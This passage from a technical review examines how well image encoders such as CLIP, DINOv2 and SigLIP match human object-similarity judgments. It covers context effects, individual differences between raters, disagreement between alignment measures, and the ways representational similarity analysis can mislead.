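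There is also evidence that text alone contains much of the structure of human similarity judgments. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), a review of work on shared structure in AI models, describes a study by Du and colleagues that analyzed odd-one-out choices by people and AI models, including the language model ChatGPT-3.5, on the 1,854 THINGS objects. The dimensions behind the language model's choices were easy to interpret and strongly resembled the human ones. If a model can learn from text that lizards belong with cats, an image encoder can learn it from captions.

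The opposing view is that any network with enough varied data will learn much the same structure. Its best-known form is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. Mineault explains that networks trained on small datasets each have their own blind spots, but only one structure fits a dense enough sample of the world. DINOv2 and ViT-G/14 fit this view well. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also fits it, reporting that separately trained vision and language networks converge on a shared code that reflects people's choices of which caption suits a picture.

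Mineault himself doubts that the hypothesis holds exactly, at least for the brain. Even where networks converge, the world itself may not be the cause. Ramidi and Scharp point out that all the data come from people living under particular conditions on Earth. People decide what to photograph and from what angle, so even a collection without captions contains a good deal of human influence. If people often photograph cats and pet lizards at home but seldom photograph leaves there, a network could learn to group the two animals because of that habit.

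The two views are compatible if captions let a network learn distinctions from far fewer pictures than it would otherwise need. That would explain why CLIP beats SimCLR when both train on 15 million pictures, while DINOv2, trained on 142 million, matches CLIP models trained on at least 400 million. This explanation best fits the present evidence for broad categories, but nobody has tested it directly, because DINOv2 and CLIP differ in both their losses and their training pictures.

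A direct test would be to train one architecture on nested sets of 15 million, 150 million and 1.5 billion captioned pictures. At each size, one version would learn from the pictures alone and another from the pictures and captions, with equal computation. The advantage of captions on THINGS should shrink towards zero as the sets grow if broad data are enough, but level off above zero if language supplies something that pictures lack. Raw and fitted scores would need to be reported separately, since the experiment on YFCC15M suggests that captions could improve one and not the other.

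A smaller experiment could test whether the relations between words matter, or only the extra information in the text. It would train three networks on the same pictures and labels. The first would be an ordinary classifier, which learns its own vector for each class. The second would use fixed vectors, taken from a language model's embeddings of the class names, so that "tabby" and "Siamese cat" are close together. The third would use the same fixed vectors but assign them to the classes at random, which might put "tabby" next to "teapot". If the second matches human similarity judgments best, the cause must be how language arranges the names, because the third differs only in which class gets which vector. If the second does no better than the first, CLIP's advantage probably comes from the additional detail in captions or from the number of pictures.

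Both experiments should include culturally defined groups, such as the Eastern and Western objects, as well as the usual animals, food and tools. Pictures alone seem most likely to be inadequate for the cultural groups, and random THINGS triplets rarely depend on them.

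## Would another task, another person or another measure change the answer?

The main THINGS results hold on a second large set of judgments collected in a different way. But people's judgments change with the surrounding pictures and the instructions, and they differ from person to person, so there is no single human similarity structure for an encoder to match. A model that agrees well with people on one measure can also do poorly on another.

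### What surrounds a picture

A frozen encoder gives two photographs the same cosine similarity whatever other images are shown with them. In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that distances can't account for human similarity judgments because these depend on context and can be asymmetric. People may judge a toy lizard to be more like a real lizard than the real lizard is like the toy, while cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can still predict judgments very well if the weights on the dimensions change with the context. When people compare the toy with the real lizard, animacy might get much more weight among other animals than among green things.

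Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment*, built this idea into a model. They used judgments that Roads and Love had collected on ImageNet photographs. In each trial, a participant saw a query picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to the query. Born and colleagues turned every trial into six triplets, each with the two chosen pictures and one of the six others. The model sees the triplet and the query, and has to name the picture that the participant did not choose. It computes the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ in the context of query $c$ as

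$$s_{ij\mid c} = \tilde x_i^\top A_c\,\tilde x_j, \qquad A_c = B_c^\top B_c$$

where $\tilde x$ is an embedding after a fixed linear transformation and scaling to length 1. A single linear layer computes $B_c$ from the query's embedding, so each query gets its own weights. In one of their examples, the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a cart with a horse. Without a query, the model groups the two vehicles and rejects the dog. With a deer as the query, it rejects the canoe, as the participant did.

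| Model | Raw | Fixed transformation | With the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| ViT-B classifier | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B, AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B, AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| ViT-B classifier, AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Adding the query raises accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points over the fixed transformation. The 15% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative.

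This gain is weaker evidence for shifting representations than it seems, because of how the researchers built the triplets. The right answer is always a picture that the participant considered less similar to the query than the other two. A model can therefore do well just by finding the picture least like the query. If $B_c$ contains only the query's own transformed embedding $\tilde c$, the formula becomes

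$$s_{ij\mid c} = (\tilde c\cdot\tilde x_i)(\tilde c\cdot\tilde x_j)$$

Suppose the deer's similarity is 0.6 to the dog, 0.5 to the cart and 0.1 to the canoe. The products are 0.30 for dog and cart, 0.06 for dog and canoe, and 0.05 for cart and canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out. This calculation needs only fixed distances. A fairer baseline would use a fixed embedding and exclude the picture furthest from the query, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. Born and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that participants never said the two pictures they chose were similar to each other.

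The first two columns are more useful here because they repeat the THINGS comparison for the same three encoders with other people and photographs. DINOv2 again leads on raw similarity, followed by SigLIP and then the classifier. After a fixed transformation, SigLIP is again about level with DINOv2, and the classifier is far behind both. The fitted scores, unlike the raw ones, come from a less strict test than on THINGS. The researchers split the data by trial, so the same photograph could appear in both training and testing.

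### What the instructions ask for

Instructions can also change people's judgments. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) gave 695 students the odd-one-out task with 190 of the THINGS objects. One group chose the two objects most similar in appearance, another the two most similar in concept or use, and a third the two most likely to occur together. Given a parrot, a chick and a tractor, the third group was supposed to pair the chick with the tractor because both could be on a farm, although the two birds are more similar as concepts. Three other groups did the same tasks with the objects' names instead of photographs.

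Each instruction produced a different table of similarities, but under any one instruction, the tables from names and from photographs were close to each other. The standard THINGS task gives no such instruction, so its table probably mixes all three kinds of similarity in unknown proportions. A linear transformation fitted to THINGS learns that mixture, which may be the wrong one for someone who wants to find objects that look alike or belong in the same room.

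In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) changed the context in which people rated medical images and household items, then trained vision models on the ratings. The models' performance differed widely between contexts. The conference abstract gives no figures and doesn't mention CLIP, but the result is a reason to expect that a transformation fitted to judgments made under one set of instructions won't be the best one for judgments made under another.

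### Whose similarity structure?

Nearly all the scores for CLIP and its rivals measure agreement with judgments pooled over many people, and the pooled judgments may not match any one person's. *MM-MDS*, a database of similarity ratings for 240 kinds of object, gives teddy bears as an example. Some people may compare the bears by colour, others by posture or by whether they wear clothes, so the pooled ratings can contain more dimensions than any single person used.

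People's similarity judgments largely agree. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, 118 of the 120 correlations between pairs of participants were significantly above zero. But one participant arranged the objects by shape instead of category, and this person's table was more similar to simple models of image features than to other people's tables. An encoder that groups objects by appearance might match this participant better than a fitted CLIP model would.

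Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, fitted a separate model to each of eight people who had arranged the same 100 photographs. They started from DreamSim, the measure that combines CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINOv1, and kept it frozen. If $e_i$ is DreamSim's embedding of picture $i$, the similarity for person $k$ is

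$$S_k(i,j) = \cos(w_k\odot e_i,\; w_k\odot e_j)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number and $w_k$ contains 1,792 weights. This is a simpler relative of the matrix $W$, which can also mix dimensions. The researchers fitted the weights on 80 photographs and tested them on pairs from the other 20. The average correlation with a person's own judgments rose from 0.245 for the original DreamSim to 0.314, and it rose for all eight people.

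Some of this gain could come from adapting DreamSim to the task and to this kind of photograph rather than to the person. But the personal models also reproduced the pattern of similarities between participants' judgments, with a correlation of 0.77, which they couldn't have done if their weights had captured only what the participants had in common.

The same eight people had viewed thousands of photographs in a brain scanner. Pairs of people with similar judgments didn't tend to have similar brain activity (correlation −0.19, not significant). Chong and colleagues then found that brain encoding models, which predict a person's brain response to a picture, preserved the differences between people's brain activity but not the differences between their judgments. Retraining these networks on the personal similarity models raised their average correlation with each person's own judgments from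 0.192 to 0.377, compared with 0.287 after retraining on the original DreamSim. The networks retrained on the personal models predicted brain responses about 9% less accurately than before.

Eight people make only 28 pairs, so the study could have missed a weak link between brains and judgments. Still, the results suggest that an image encoder can be "human-like" in different ways, by matching an average person's judgments, a particular person's judgments or a particular person's brain activity.

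One encoder can serve everyone, after a personal adjustment, if people use the same dimensions but weight them differently, though it may not if they use different dimensions. Higashi (2026) compared these possibilities in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. For faces, giving each person a positive weight on each shared dimension was enough to account for the differences. In one set of odd-one-out judgments on faces, using 20 of a person's answers raised the accuracy of predicting their other answers from 58.8% to 65.0%. With dimensions derived from CLIP's image features, accuracy also rose for faces the model had never seen, from 57.4% to 62.9%. The gain was at most one percentage point on another set of face triplets, where people agreed more closely.

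Positive weights alone were not enough to model how much people liked artworks, because 28% of raters preferred the opposite end of an abstract-to-figurative dimension from the majority. Such a difference in preference doesn't affect similarity, because reversing the sign of one dimension in both embeddings leaves their dot product unchanged.

If the face results extend to objects, $W$ describes people's average weights on dimensions that most of them share. A model with personal weights could then score well above the noise ceiling on THINGS, because that ceiling limits only models that give everyone the same answer. An improvement of six points per person would also be much larger than the gaps between the best fitted encoders, which are under a point, so the best encoder might differ from person to person.

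Individual differences alone don't explain why encoders match people less well on fine distinctions. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* reports that people differ in how they arrange four pictures from one category. On the Levels triplets, however, people agreed with the majority slightly more often for three members of one category than for three unrelated things, while fitted SigLIP agreed with it less often.

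### Do the measures agree with each other?

Models that predicted people's choices well in Demircan and colleagues' learning tasks also tended to do well on THINGS (a correlation of 0.54 for raw accuracy) but not on NIGHTS. The link with THINGS is unsurprising because the tasks' hidden rules came from THINGS judgments. The correlation was only 0.35 with Peterson and colleagues' similarity ratings, which are independent of THINGS.

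Agreement with people on one measure, ClickMe, correlated negatively (−0.48) with agreement on the learning tasks. ClickMe records which parts of a picture people consider important for recognizing the object, and a model agrees with them if its output depends most on the same parts. Demircan and colleagues suggest that matching people at the level of pixels may conflict with matching them at the level of meaning. But the correlation could also come from differences between families of models. If classifiers did better on ClickMe and CLIP models did better on the learning tasks, the correlation would be negative even if the two kinds of agreement were unrelated within each family. Calculating the correlation separately for each family would help to test this.

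Training a model to match one measure doesn't reliably improve its match to the others either. Demircan and colleagues tested three methods for making models more human-like, and none consistently improved predictions of people's choices in the learning tasks. DreamSim, which was trained on NIGHTS, made the predictions worse. gLocal improved them for some models, but it was fitted to the same THINGS judgments used to create the tasks' rules, so this is weak evidence that it would help elsewhere.

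The tests of broad similarity give more consistent results. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks with higher raw scores also tended to have higher fitted scores, with correlations of 0.77 on THINGS, 0.75 on the Cichy arrangements and 0.52 on King's. Fitted image-text models also beat ordinary classifiers on all three datasets, so their lead doesn't depend on the odd-one-out task. But that lead is in comparing kinds of object, and the results on NIGHTS and ClickMe show that it doesn't extend to every form of agreement with people.

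### What THINGS rewards

Every THINGS triplet shows three different nameable objects, so a model could do well by naming each object and comparing what the names mean.

THINGS accuracy barely reflects whether an encoder keeps the details that distinguish photographs of the same kind of object. An encoder that gave every photograph of a lizard the same vector, every photograph of a cat another, and so on, could score near the ceiling on THINGS if those vectors were arranged according to human judgments. It could only guess on triplets of three lizards. CLIP after the naive transform comes close to this, yet it did as well on THINGS as the gLocal version, which kept such details.

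Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that people's judgments of these objects depend heavily on what they know about them. People who read only the names produced tables similar to those from people who saw photographs, even when asked about appearance. The picture task may exaggerate this similarity because it drew at random from ten photographs of each object, which averaged out the peculiarities of any single photograph.

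CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions, which often name the main object in a picture, so this design may favour them. Their advantage is smaller on fine-grained Levels triplets, where all three pictures could have the same name, which is consistent with this. But DINOv2, which was trained without captions, also has a high fitted score, so word knowledge can't be essential.

A simple check would be to replace each THINGS photograph with another of the same object, keep the human answers, and score the encoder again. If the answers mainly reflect what people know about the named objects, a good encoder should score about the same. A sharp drop would mean the encoder had been matching details of the original photographs.

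### Can a high correlation mislead?

Two systems can get a high RSA score while responding to different features, because RSA compares only their tables of distances. Suppose one system compares objects by the straight-line distance between points and another by the angle between them. Of the points (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), the first two are the most alike by both measures. If we replace (2, 0) with (5, 0), the angle between the first two is still zero, but (1, 0) is now closer in distance to (0, 1) than to (5, 0).

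*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) calls the misleading match a "mimic effect" and its dependence on the chosen objects a "modulation effect". The paper demonstrates both with VGG-16 networks trained to sort small pictures into ten categories. One network learned from ordinary pictures, and others learned from pictures that each had a single added pixel whose position revealed the category. These other networks relied entirely on the pixel, and their accuracy was close to chance without it.

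In one version, the researchers placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network treated as similar. When the test pictures contained the pixels, this network's table of distances matched the ordinary network's almost as well as two ordinary networks' tables matched each other. Other placements produced much weaker matches. In another experiment, the researchers placed the pixels according to a tree of categories, with animate things near one another and faces nearer to other faces than to bodies. The resulting network correlated with activity in a high-level visual area of the human brain as well as a network trained on natural pictures did.

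This matters for CLIP because photographs of objects also fall into a tree of categories, and many image features correlate with those categories. If most animals appear outdoors and most furniture indoors, an encoder that encoded only the background would separate animals from furniture much as people do. Odd-one-out accuracy has the same weakness, since it too depends only on which distances are smaller. A regression that predicts a property such as animacy from CLIP's features could also succeed by using the background. Agreement across several datasets doesn't solve the problem if their photographs share the confound.

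The modulation effect may also explain why the relative ranking of CLIP's ResNet-50 and DINOv2 reverses between the Cichy and King arrangements. Each set has fewer than 150 photographs, so the choice of objects could easily reverse a small lead.

Dujmović and colleagues write that their results "are not an indictment of RSA per se". They object to inferring similar mechanisms from similar distances. They also built their confounds deliberately and have not identified one that produces the high scores on natural photographs. Their criticism therefore does not undermine the finding that CLIP's fitted distances resemble people's, which is a claim only about distances and does not establish that CLIP compares objects by the same features as people.

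In the wider debate over networks as models of human vision, researchers disagree about what to do next. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, argue that networks predict brain data well only in studies that make no attempt to rule out confounds. They cite work by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam in which RSA scores fell greatly once researchers altered the pictures to test specific theories. Replying to an earlier paper by Bowers and colleagues, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* that researchers need not choose between natural pictures and controlled experiments. Controlled experiments can test precise questions but can miss what vision has to do in realistic conditions, while large sets of natural pictures allow broad comparisons of models but may not show which mechanism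 is at work. Golan and colleagues want models that can explain both kinds of data.

A low RSA score can mislead too. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that two networks with the same underlying features can have very different tables if one contains more copies of some features than the other. In the lizard example, the matrix $W$ multiplied animacy by 3, which has the same effect on dot products as including nine copies of it. Differences in the number of copies could explain part of the gap between CLIP's raw and fitted scores. The paper also describes ways to remove the parts of an embedding that are irrelevant to the task before comparing tables.

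Networks that do the same task can also differ in this way. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that, for simple linear networks, RSA reliably reflects whether two networks compute the same function only if some constraint allows only one table of similarities for each function. Ordinary classification doesn't impose such a constraint, as the swap of raccoons and Siamese cats illustrated. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that simple features can dominate a table, so two networks that both compute a complex property can look less similar to each other than to a network that computes only simple ones.

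Golan and colleagues recommend testing models on "controversial stimuli", pictures for which the models make conflicting predictions. A confound that helps two encoders equally can't determine which one better matches people's judgments of these pictures. The comparison of the two retrained ViT-B classifiers was a test of this kind, and people's judgments agreed more with the human-fitted version.

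Even that test used unaltered photographs, so the winning version might only have used the backgrounds more as people do. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* recommends altering images to remove such confounds. For CLIP, researchers could put the lizard on a sofa and the armchair in a forest, then compare people's choice of the odd one out with the encoder's again. If only the encoder's choice changed, its earlier agreement with people must have depended partly on the background.
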